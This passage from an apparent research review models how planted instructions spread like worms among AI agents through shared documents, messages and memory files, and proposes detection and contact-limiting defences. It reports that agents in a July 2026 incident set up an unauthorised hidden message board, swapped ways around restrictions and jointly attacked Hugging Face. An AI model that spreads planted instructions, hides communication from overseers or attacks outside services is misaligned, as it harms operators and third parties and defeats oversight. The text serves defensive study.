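| Wu and colleagues | Four model setups | One recipient at a time | No infection count, only whether the recipient carries out a prohibited action |

Only Zhang and colleagues required every infected agent to pass the instruction on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also reports a stricter count of "full" infections, in which an agent's memory keeps both the goal and the instruction to spread it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of agents had the goal but only 71% were fully infected.

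Checking memory files can also miss infections. In one test by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 didn't write the idea to memory, apparently because the model wasn't capable enough, so they were counted as healthy regardless of what they had told other agents.

### Reproduction numbers from shared documents

In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants couldn't contact one another. They read, wrote and edited documents when their users asked, on a fixed schedule. The researchers planted an instruction in one document and recorded which assistants picked it up.

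In the main experiments, an infected assistant sent each new document to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the instruction before the document went to the next reader. The results therefore don't show how well assistants copy an instruction on their own.

The three larger simulations each started with three planted documents and ran for up to 60 time steps. The researchers traced each infection to the last suspect document the agent had read before it was infected. They used these links to calculate R for each model.

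| Model | Agents infected, small simulations | Chance that reading an infected document infects | Agents infected, large simulations | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 60–80% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 77–97% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.7 |

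The early values of R are rough because each comes from only 19 to 30 infected agents. Kimi-K2.6 has the highest value mainly because one agent infected 19 others. Without that agent, Kimi-K2.6's R would be about 1.4.

With a median generation interval of 10 steps and an overall early R of 1.66, the number of infected agents should have doubled about every 14 steps (10 × ln 2/ln 1.66). Instead, it grew roughly linearly, by about one agent every two steps. The researchers attribute this to the limited number of encounters with infected documents and the shrinking pool of uninfected agents.

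The design of the simulations probably contributed too. Each group of 30 starts with three infected agents, so three doublings bring the total to 24 and leave little room for exponential growth. Most infected agents also picked up the goal on or soon after their first turn, so the curve partly reflects when the schedule gave each agent its first task. A larger population with a less regular schedule might behave differently.

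The design of the large simulations also makes an early R above 1 less surprising. The researchers built them so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially infect everyone, and gave each agent two to six independent documents through which the instruction could reach it.

The most prolific 20% of infected agents caused 69% of the infections that the researchers could trace, while about 53% infected nobody. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others directly, and each was the agent whose documents had the most readers in its run.

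Documents also kept spreading the instruction after the agents that wrote them had moved on. One document written at step 5 infected 14 agents over the next 41 steps. In another run, a chain of infections stopped for 23 steps and then resumed. Resetting an infected agent's memory therefore isn't enough, because a document still in circulation can reinfect it.

Without the attacker's server, the instruction spread much less. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it fully infected 21% of agents and reached a second agent in 30% of runs. Agents usually lost the instruction by leaving it out of the documents they wrote. Those that had it in memory omitted it from 32% of documents at the first hop and about 65% at the next two.

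### The chance of infection per contact

The scan-budget threshold applies to agents too. If each contact infects with probability p, R exceeds 1 only when an infected agent makes more than 1/p contacts on average.

In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, p ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5, which puts the threshold between 1.2 and 2.5 contacts. The average over all 2,250 trials was 63%. In each contact, the infected agent could make up to three attempts of up to eight turns each. The success rate on the first attempt alone was between 22% and 62%.

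The instruction travelled further when agents didn't have to copy it themselves. In 90 test chains capped at five hops, it travelled an average of 4.1 hops when agents shared a link to the text and 4.8 when they recommended an infected add-on. When each agent had to write out the instruction, its wording became vaguer and less authoritative, and the average was 3.0 hops.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether agents would adopt an idea from ordinary conversation. Six agents shared a coding project, and one of them had instructions to spread an idea by direct message. Some ideas were mostly harmless, such as a deep love of whales. Others were that one country should dominate, or that AI systems should dominate humans.

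Harmful ideas generally spread less well. The AI supremacy idea infected agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna runs that reached a fourth hop fell from 24% to 8% when the planted goal was to weaken security, leak data or falsify records.

The team's layout also affected how far the idea spread. When the first agent could message all five others, it could infect the whole team directly, so a high infection count didn't show that newly infected agents would infect anyone else. In a second layout, the first agent could reach only one other, which would have to persuade the rest. Few agents adopted the idea there, because it often failed at the second hop. The second layout is the more informative test of R, since only the first agent had been told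 to spread the idea.

The probability p also depends on how much effort went into wording the instruction. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an automated search needed 109 trial runs to find wording that spread among GPT-OSS-120B agents, and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped a search for Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. A low infection rate may therefore only reflect too short a search.

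A warning can lower p, but the two studies that tested one got very different results. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. Zhang and colleagues tested security rules taken from the OpenClaw community, and the strictest reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. The infected agent often read the rules and the planted instruction in the same configuration file and followed whichever was more specific.

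### Projected epidemics

Zhang and colleagues also projected what would happen among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each agent meets five others per "interaction cycle" and infects them at the measured rates. For Minimax-M2.5, that gives

5 × 0.84 = 4.20

new infections per infected agent per cycle. The paper labels this number R0, but it measures growth in one cycle. An agent that stays infected goes on infecting others in later cycles, so R also depends on how long the infection lasts.

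The projection assumes that owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. Zhang and colleagues convert growth and cleaning to continuous rates and divide one by the other:

ln(1 + 4.20) / −ln(1 − 0.05) ≈ 1.65/0.051 ≈ 32

The same calculation gives 21 for Kimi-K2.5. These are the ratios to compare with R, but the five contacts and the 5% cleaning rate are assumptions, and nobody has observed an outbreak of this kind. A cycle has no fixed length, so the projection gives no doubling time in hours.

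The paper gives two figures for how long it would take to infect nearly all Minimax-M2.5 agents, about five cycles in one passage and seven to eight in another. The second is more plausible, because an infection that starts with one agent and multiplies by 5.2 each cycle needs at least 6.4 cycles to reach 40,000 agents.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning alone can't prevent a large outbreak, because at least 37% of agents would stay infected even if owners cleaned half of them every cycle. But under the same equations, an outbreak would die out if owners cleaned more than 67% per cycle for Kimi-K2.5, or 81% for Minimax-M2.5. Whether owners could do that depends on how long a cycle lasts.

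Wu and colleagues add a second source of infections, which they call accidental mutation. An agent may begin some prohibited behaviour by itself, without having met an infected agent. If this happens with probability p0 in each decision, the chance of at least one case in M independent decisions is

1 − (1 − p0)^M

With a probability of one in a million, a million decisions have a 63% chance of producing a case. Whether the behaviour then spreads depends on

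R = λq/γ

where λ is the rate at which an infected agent passes its work to others, q is the probability that a recipient continues the behaviour, and γ is the rate at which infected agents recover.

Wu and colleagues tested how easily agents continue such behaviour by giving them an unfinished record of harmful work, created with a modified model, and telling them to continue it. Across 20 scenarios, the four model setups carried out the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% during normal tasks. When the researchers asked for the same action without the record, the rates were 5 to 45 percentage points lower.

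Each setup ran each scenario only once, so zero on normal tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The record also appeared as the agent's own earlier work, which may be more persuasive than a message from a stranger. The test didn't measure whether agents passed the behaviour on, and Wu and colleagues say R remains unmeasured.

Infected agents may rarely recover unless someone intervenes. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infected agents kept the planted goal in memory with no measurable loss over 15 steps. The instruction that Zhang and colleagues planted survived five restarts in all 90 tests.

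### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

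The published timeline doesn't allow a useful estimate of R, because very different values fit the same total. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message. If all the others responded to the first agent, that agent infected at least 49 others. If the group grew over four generations instead, R was only about 2.3.

Later growth is even harder to interpret because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so a jump in participants could simply reflect a new batch. Many agents also stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. But METR traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so someone with access to the transcripts might work out which agents influenced which.

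Even then, some agents may have behaved alike without influencing one another. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same internal model, and they were working on the same set of tests, many of which were impossible to solve as intended. Copies of one model that meet the same obstacle may try the same workaround.

This explanation seems plausible for the board itself. Agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, and researchers told METR that the models had tended to create such boards since May. Wu and colleagues list common inputs and independent discovery as possible reasons why agents gathered in the same place.

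Imitation seems the more likely explanation for the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. They had started at different times but changed their behaviour at the same time, which is hard to explain by a habit that appears at a certain stage of a task.

A firmer answer would require comparing the exposed agents with agents that had the same model and tasks but never saw the board. If a share p1 of exposed agents and p0 of unexposed agents joined in, contact would account for roughly the difference, p1 − p0. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so a suitable unexposed group may exist, but METR's analysis included only agents that had used the board.

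### Growth and contacts as warning signs

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested only one worm-detection sign on agents, the content they pass on. Using the other signs is still a proposal, though the measurements suggest how well each might work.

The trend filter looks for growth at a constant percentage rate. If infections increase by one agent every two steps, the growth rate falls from 10% a step with five agents infected to 2% with 25. The filter might classify such an outbreak as noise, as it might have done with the first version of Code Red. The epidemic that Zhang and colleagues project does grow exponentially, but it is almost over after eight cycles. The filter used 29 readings to identify the simulated Code Red, so a monitor would need several readings per cycle.

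Counting new contacts between agents would have revealed nothing in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, because infected assistants exchanged documents with the same people as before. However, between 96% and 100% of them also sent at least one document to the attacker's server, which was a new address for them. A monitor could look for many assistants starting to contact the same address, the reverse of scanning, but it would miss the version of the attack that worked without a server.

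In the Hugging Face incident, the main board was hidden in a software repository that the agents were allowed to use. A list of unfamiliar destinations wouldn't have exposed it, but the amount of activity might have. The relevant part of the repository held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belonged to the board. After a first inspection, METR estimated that fewer than 5% of the rest came from normal use.

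Failed contacts are a weaker sign of infection among agents than among machines, because the other agent usually exists and receives the message. The closest equivalent is a refusal. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents read an infected document, 69% of them adopted the goal, which is close to the 70% success rate that Schechter and colleagues assumed for a healthy machine's connections.

Refusals could be more useful for detection when the targeted models resist. In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, 78% of first attempts on Kimi-K2.5 failed. If every failure were a visible refusal, the original test by Jung and colleagues, which flags a machine when its failures outnumber its successes by four, would need about seven contacts on average. But some of the Kimi-K2.5 agents accepted the instruction and failed at a later stage, so a monitor would see fewer refusals than failures. Agents would also need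 a way to report refusals.

### Content, chains and decoys

*Share-Borne AI Virus* used a commercial classifier to check agents' memories for instructions that looked planted. The classifier flagged all 104 infected memories and none of 104 harmless ones. It also caught all 12 samples in which another model had reworded the instruction.

The harmless memories in that test contained only facts and preferences. When the researchers added legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering, the classifier flagged all 24. When they instead asked it whether an instruction came from someone other than the user, it flagged only four and still caught every infected memory from the main attack.

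It did much worse on false beliefs that came without an instruction to spread them, catching only one of five. The other tests mostly used variations of one attack, so a very different instruction might escape detection more easily.

This method examines one memory at a time. A monitor could instead look for the same text in many agents' files, as some worm detectors look for repeated content in network traffic. In the test without a server, between 72% and 80% of the infected documents contained the spreading instruction word for word, so a search for exact copies would have found most of them. However, the test involved only 69 documents, and the search would also match many ordinary templates and email signatures.

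Chains of infection among AI agents would be difficult to recognise from contacts alone. The detector by Ellis and colleagues works because a normal network connection usually ends at a server. But in an office, it is normal for one assistant to summarise a report and another to use the summary. A chain would be suspicious only if the same unusual instruction moved along it.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* reconstructed such chains after each run. The researchers could check the document behind a link in 24 cases, and it was infected in 23 of them. But they already knew which agents were infected, and a monitor would have to find that out during the outbreak. They suggest starting with documents by the most widely read agents, since those caused many of the infections.

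A decoy agent could work like a network telescope. It would have no user and no real work, so any new goal in its memory must have come from outside or from the model itself. A second decoy with no access to shared files or messages would help distinguish these two sources. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that idle agents without a task or identity of their own were more susceptible. Decoys would therefore be sensitive detectors, but they would not reliably show how easily working agents become infected.

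An instruction that spreads through shared documents will reach a decoy only if someone shares those documents with it, whereas a random scan can reach a decoy by chance. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, between 18% and 55% of the documents that uninfected agents read were infected, depending on the model. A decoy that read the same documents would find an infected one after about two to six documents on average, but it would take longer early in an outbreak, when a warning is most useful. The operator would also have to keep the decoy from sharing anything it wrote, because the decoy could otherwise spread the infection.

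Decoys couldn't easily show how many agents were infected. What reaches a decoy depends on who sends it documents, so its operator couldn't scale up the decoy's count to estimate the total. CAIDA's IPv6 telescope has the same limitation.

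## Limiting new contacts among AI agents

Decoys and content checks find an infected agent only after an instruction has started to spread. A limit on new contacts, like the virus throttle on a machine, would already be in force by then and wouldn't have to recognise the instruction. Most of the design below is inference, because the tests described in this section varied which agents could reach one another, not how quickly an agent could make new contacts.

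### What counts as a contact

On a network, a contact is an attempt to reach an address. An AI agent can reach other agents in several ways, so a limit on only one would leave the rest open.

| Route | What to count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Each different recipient, including everyone in a group | Messages may not all pass through one service |
| Shared document | Each different agent that reads it | New readers may appear weeks later |
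| Message board or wiki | Each different reader of a post | An outside site may not reveal who read it |
| Outside tool or service | Each new address or account | Another agent may collect the data there |
| New sub-agent | One contact for the agent that starts it | The sub-agent can make contacts of its own |

Some routes between agents bypass the messaging tool. Wu and colleagues sent data between containers on a shared network, and a counter on the agents' messaging tool would not have recorded it. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network blocked the transfer, but programs inside it still ran. Another testing system, Harbor, gives each project its own network, and a direct read between two projects failed. An operator would have to close such unintended routes first, because a limit can only count contacts that pass through it.

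### Translating the throttle

HP's throttle kept a working set of five recent addresses and released one new contact a second. That limit would be far too loose for office assistants. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an agent's documents reached an average of 3.6 different readers over more than 50 time steps, so even a limit of one new reader per step would rarely have delayed anything. The right interval depends on the work, and might be an hour for an office assistant but a minute for a coding team.

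The operator also has to choose whether to limit new contacts by time or by turns, where a turn is one round of reading, deciding and acting. If the limit is per turn, an infected agent could take many short, pointless turns to earn more contacts. A limit based on time prevents this, but an agent that runs all night can still make many contacts before anyone looks. Releasing messages on a timer and capping total contacts between reviews would address both problems.

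The working set should last for weeks, because an assistant may write to a regular partner only every few days. When the set is full, it makes sense to remove the partner the agent contacted least recently.

The throttle should delay only the message or the new reader's access, so that the agent can continue with other work. It should also notify the agent that the message is waiting, because otherwise the agent may resend it or look for another route. A waiting SYN packet contains little more than an address, but a reviewer can read a waiting message and see whether the agent is sending the same text to everyone.

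Suppose an assistant normally works with four other agents. Its working set holds up to five contacts. The throttle allows one new contact an hour and halts the assistant once ten messages are waiting. At 10:00 the assistant starts writing to thirty agents it has never contacted, one every five seconds.

| Time | Event | Messages waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Messages to the four usual partners go out at once | 0 |
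| 10:00:00 | The first new recipient takes the free place, and the message goes out at once | 0 |
| 10:00:05 | The message to the second new recipient joins the queue | 1 |
| 10:00:50 | The message to the eleventh joins the queue, and the throttle halts the assistant | 10 |
| 10:20:00 | A reviewer reads the queue and approves or deletes the messages | 0 |

Only one of the thirty agents receives a message before the review. HP's limit of 100 waiting packets would not have halted this assistant, so agents need a much lower threshold.

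The assistant may simply have been inviting 30 people's assistants to a meeting. If so, the reviewer approves the messages and they go out about 20 minutes late. Without a reviewer, the last invitation would go out 29 hours after the first.

### Spread through usual partners

The assistant in this example can still infect its four usual partners, because the throttle doesn't limit messages sent to them. Whether this matters depends on p, the chance that a contact produces a new infection.

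The next table uses two measured values of p. For the lower value, Papadopoulos and colleagues let an infected agent meet one new agent at a time and erased its conversation between meetings. Agents that had kept the idea only in an ordinary file infected the next agent in 17% of meetings. Zhang and colleagues measured the higher value, 84%, for Minimax-M2.5.

| | Agents contacted | R at p = 17% | R at p = 84% |
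|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 34 | 5.8 | 29 |
| Throttle as in the example | 5 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| No new contacts allowed | 4 | 0.68 | 3.4 |

The throttle brings R below 1 at 17%, but at 84% the outbreak keeps growing through usual partners even if the assistant can't make any new contacts. These values are slightly too high for later generations, because one of an agent's partners is usually the agent that infected it.

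Exempting repeat contacts from the limit is also riskier for agents than for machines. A worm can't infect an immune machine by trying again, but an agent that ignores an instruction once may follow it the next time. In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, allowing three attempts instead of one nearly doubled the success rate with Kimi-K2.5. A limiter could therefore count unusually frequent messages to the same recipient as well as new recipients.

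### How small a budget would have to be

A scan budget of up to 11,930 contacts could keep Code Red's R, the average number of new infections each infected machine causes, at or below 1, because so few contacts found a victim. For agents, a budget of six contacts would do the same only if p, the chance that a contact infects another agent, is no more than about 16%.

Most of the measured values are higher. Multiplying two rates from *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives an estimate of p. Infected GPT-5.6 Luna agents put the planted goal into roughly 42% of the documents they wrote, and 69% of the agents that read an infected document adopted the goal. An agent that reads one document written by an infected agent therefore has about a 29% chance of becoming infected.

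| Situation | p | Largest budget with R ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 1 in 11,930 | 11,930 |
| Idea kept in an ordinary file (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | 17% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, estimate per document (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) | 29% | 3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 40% | 2 |
| Idea kept in the file loaded at every start (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | 55% | 1 |
| Minimax-M2.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 84% | 1 |

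An agent's budget has to count its usual partners as well as new contacts, because it could infect either. With a budget of five, an agent with four usual partners could make only one new contact before the next review.

Ordinary work seems to need more than a budget of one to three contacts. In the small simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each person had between 2.1 and 4.1 sharing partners on average, depending on the workload, and in the large ones, people had between three and nine. The researchers generated these workflows, so the numbers reflect what they considered realistic, not what deployed agents do. To set a budget, an operator would need records of real agent work, as Sellke and colleagues had with the Berkeley connection records. But if the simulated numbers are roughly right, such a small budget would constantly interrupt normal work.

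### Tests with fewer partners

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested how the number of partners affects the spread of a false answer. Six copies of the model grok-4.3 answered 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. The researchers gave one agent a false answer, and its partners received that answer as a report with a stated reliability of 80%.

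| Partners per agent | Partners of the first agent that accepted the false answer, on average | Share of the other five agents that eventually accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

(The last column comes from the 12 questions for which the researchers let the spread run to its end.)

The agents accepted the false answer exactly when their own source was less reliable than the report, which was true for two of the six. This fixed p at one third, so the experiment mainly confirms that R rises in proportion to the number of partners. The false answer reached every agent that would accept it with four or five partners, but only about 60% of them with two, because agents that rejected it didn't pass it on.

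The experiment didn't measure how well the agents worked with fewer partners. Niu and colleagues address this with a separate model, in which each agent takes a majority vote between its own answer and those of its partners. If each answer is right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 partners to reach 90% accuracy. R is the number of partners multiplied by the exposure per partner and the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error. With an exposure of 0.12 and a chance of one third, R stays below 1 for up to 24 partners:

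24 × 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.96

So between 16 and 24 partners would satisfy the requirements for both accuracy and safety. If the chance of adoption is two thirds, R exceeds 1 with 13 or more partners, and no number of partners satisfies both. In simulations with 32 agents and an adoption chance of one third, errors spread to at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs with 16 partners and 19.6% of runs with 30.

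The voting model assumes that agents make independent mistakes. Copies of the same AI model often make the same mistakes, so extra partners would probably improve accuracy less than the voting model predicts.

Capping an agent's partners also differs from capping its messages. Niu and colleagues show that if each agent has a fixed total to divide among its partners, R in their model doesn't depend on the number of partners, because adding partners weakens each link by the same factor. A limit on total messages could therefore slow an outbreak while still letting agents consult a wide range of others, though it would also restrict long conversations.

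*Share-Borne AI Virus* offers less encouraging evidence for limiting partners. Across its 36 small simulations, the number of partners had almost no correlation with the share of agents infected. The correlation was positive for GPT-OSS-120B and negative for GPT-5.6 Luna. The number of partners varied little, and the planted instruction could reach every agent in every simulation, so a much stricter limit that cut some agents off might have had a clearer effect.

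Some evidence suggests that moderate limits need not harm useful work. A 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, cited by Niu and colleagues, found that moderately sparse networks of agents can suppress errors while preserving useful information. But *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that defences that reduced the spread of malicious instructions could also impair collaboration.

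### Lowering p or cleaning sooner

Halving p reduces R as much as halving the number of contacts, and agents can keep all their partners.

One way to lower p is to restrict the notes an infected agent can leave for itself. In the test of successive meetings, each agent could edit a file that the system added to its standing instructions at the start of every session. Of the infected agents, 88% stored the idea in that file, and they infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The other 12% stored it in an ordinary file and infected the next agent in only 17% of meetings, mainly because they usually didn't mention the idea in their next session.

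Making the start-up file read-only might therefore reduce p from about 50% to 17%. An agent with four partners would then have an R of about 0.7 without any contact limit. This assumes that the agents that used the start-up file would have behaved like the others if they couldn't edit it.

A warning about self-spreading ideas may do even more. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that its protection held even when they searched for new wordings to defeat it. Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker effect for security rules. An effect that size would raise the largest safe budget only from one contact to two.

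Cleaning infected agents sooner also lowers R. In the large simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, half of the onward infections happened ten or more steps after the agent responsible was itself infected. Resetting each infected agent and withdrawing its documents ten steps after its infection would have prevented about half of the infections and lowered the average early R from 1.66 to about 0.8. For Kimi-K2.6, with an early R of 2.1, ten steps would have been slightly too late to bring R below 1, but seven would have been soon enough.

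This estimate depends on operators finding every infected agent in time. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that once many agents are infected, operators would have to reset most of them at once, because any infected agents left could reinfect the ones that had been reset. A contact limit can help by slowing the spread while operators search.

### One post with hundreds of readers

A post on a message board counts as one contact for the agent that writes it, even if hundreds of other agents read it. If 300 agents read a post and 1% become infected, R is 3. A throttle that counts only the sender's contacts would let the post through without delay.

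Shared documents have the same effect. In one of the large simulations, a single document led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections. A document can also infect agents after an earlier reader was unaffected. In another simulation, the first agent to read a planted document ignored the instruction, but three later readers adopted it. Those three and the agents infected after them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections.

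A limiter could count readers instead. It might let the first three agents open a new document and make the others wait until a person or a classifier has checked it. The count would have to cover all of an author's unchecked documents together, because an infected agent could otherwise write ten documents and reach thirty readers. Any later edit would require a new check, so each change to a document that everyone needs, such as a staff handbook, would cause one delay.

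*Share-Borne AI Virus* recommends checking the most widely shared documents first. This would help less with GPT-5.6 Luna, because its early R was above 1 even though none of its agents infected more than three others.

A limit can also apply to the reading agent, for example by capping how many documents from unfamiliar authors it opens in a day. Such a limit protects the agent it restricts, so the agent's owner has more reason to accept the delay than with a limit on outgoing contacts.

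An outbreak may stay small despite a large audience, because p may be lower for posts than for direct messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to find ideas that would spread through its posts, but failed. The agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other posts diluted the message. Even when a post infected one agent, that agent's own posts were too vague to infect others. The only moderate success relied partly on a conventional program that changed the agent's files.

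The Hugging Face attack suggests that a board used for a shared task may be more dangerous. Wu and colleagues also describe a public wiki with about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. Some of these agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. A limiter that counted addresses would have recorded only visits to one website.

### Restarts and new identities

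If the contact count is kept in the agent's conversation, a restart erases it, but the infection survives in the agent's files. An agent with a budget of five contacts could make fifty in ten sessions. The count therefore has to be stored somewhere the agent can't change, and a restart shouldn't reset it.

An agent should get a new budget only after a review of its memory and the documents it has written. If reviews often miss infections, the budget becomes a slow rate limit, as it does with scan budgets for machines.

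Limits on new contacts are harder to enforce when agents can easily create new identities. Twycross and Williamson kept a separate working set and queue for each source address, so that one throttle could serve several machines behind a gateway. If a limiter did the same for agent names, an infected agent could start a sub-agent or register a new account and get an empty working set. With five contacts per identity, twenty identities could reach a hundred agents.

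The simplest solution is to count every sub-agent's contacts toward the limit of the agent or person that started it. This shared limit must not grow with the number of sub-agents, or it would offer no protection. That would seriously restrict systems that legitimately split a task among hundreds of agents. Their operator could count only contacts outside the group, but an instruction could then spread within the group without limit.

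### Where to place the limit

A limiter can run in the agent's own software, in the program that assigns work to agents (the orchestrator), in the messaging or storage service, or at the company that provides the model.

| Placement | What it can count | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | All tool use, including new outside addresses | Readers of shared documents, and anything after the agent disables the limiter |
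| Orchestrator | New sub-agents and assigned partners across restarts | Contacts through shared files, networks or outside sites |
| Messaging or storage service | Recipients and readers for all agents that use the service | Contacts through any other service |
| Model provider | Similar text and tool requests across many customers' agents | Agents on other models, and who eventually reads a document |

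The messaging or storage service seems the best place for the main limit, because the service can count readers and the agent can't easily switch the limit off. The limit also needs a network rule that blocks other routes. In OpenClaw, the system used in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, agents can fetch pages from any public website by default. Restricting agents to a list of approved addresses, or requiring the user's permission before an upload to a new one, would have stopped the main version of the paper's attack.

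Such a list wouldn't have blocked the Hugging Face board, but the operator of the repository that held it could have counted the agents writing to and reading from it. A model provider might have noticed the same messages in many agents' conversations, but only by inspecting customers' text, which raises privacy concerns.

### When the delay is worth it

The strongest argument for contact limits is that they don't require anyone to know what the harmful instruction looks like. An agent that suddenly writes to thirty new contacts is unusual whatever its messages contain, and holding the messages does little harm if a reviewer is available. When p is low, the limit can also make an outbreak die out instead of growing.

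But an agent doing honest work also sometimes has to contact many others quickly, such as when it joins a new project, announces a change or looks for a supplier. The agents with the most readers are the most dangerous if infected, but delaying them would probably also hold up the most work. Reviewers who receive too many harmless requests may start approving requests without reading them.

Limits on new contacts also do little when an instruction spreads between regular partners, as it did in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

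Contact limits therefore seem best suited to large networks where agents of different owners meet as strangers and p is fairly low. In a small team that shares documents all day, a warning, a read-only start-up file and checks on shared documents would probably achieve more. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that in current coding teams, an attacker who controls one agent can often reach the machine that all the agents share. The attacker then doesn't need the instruction to spread.
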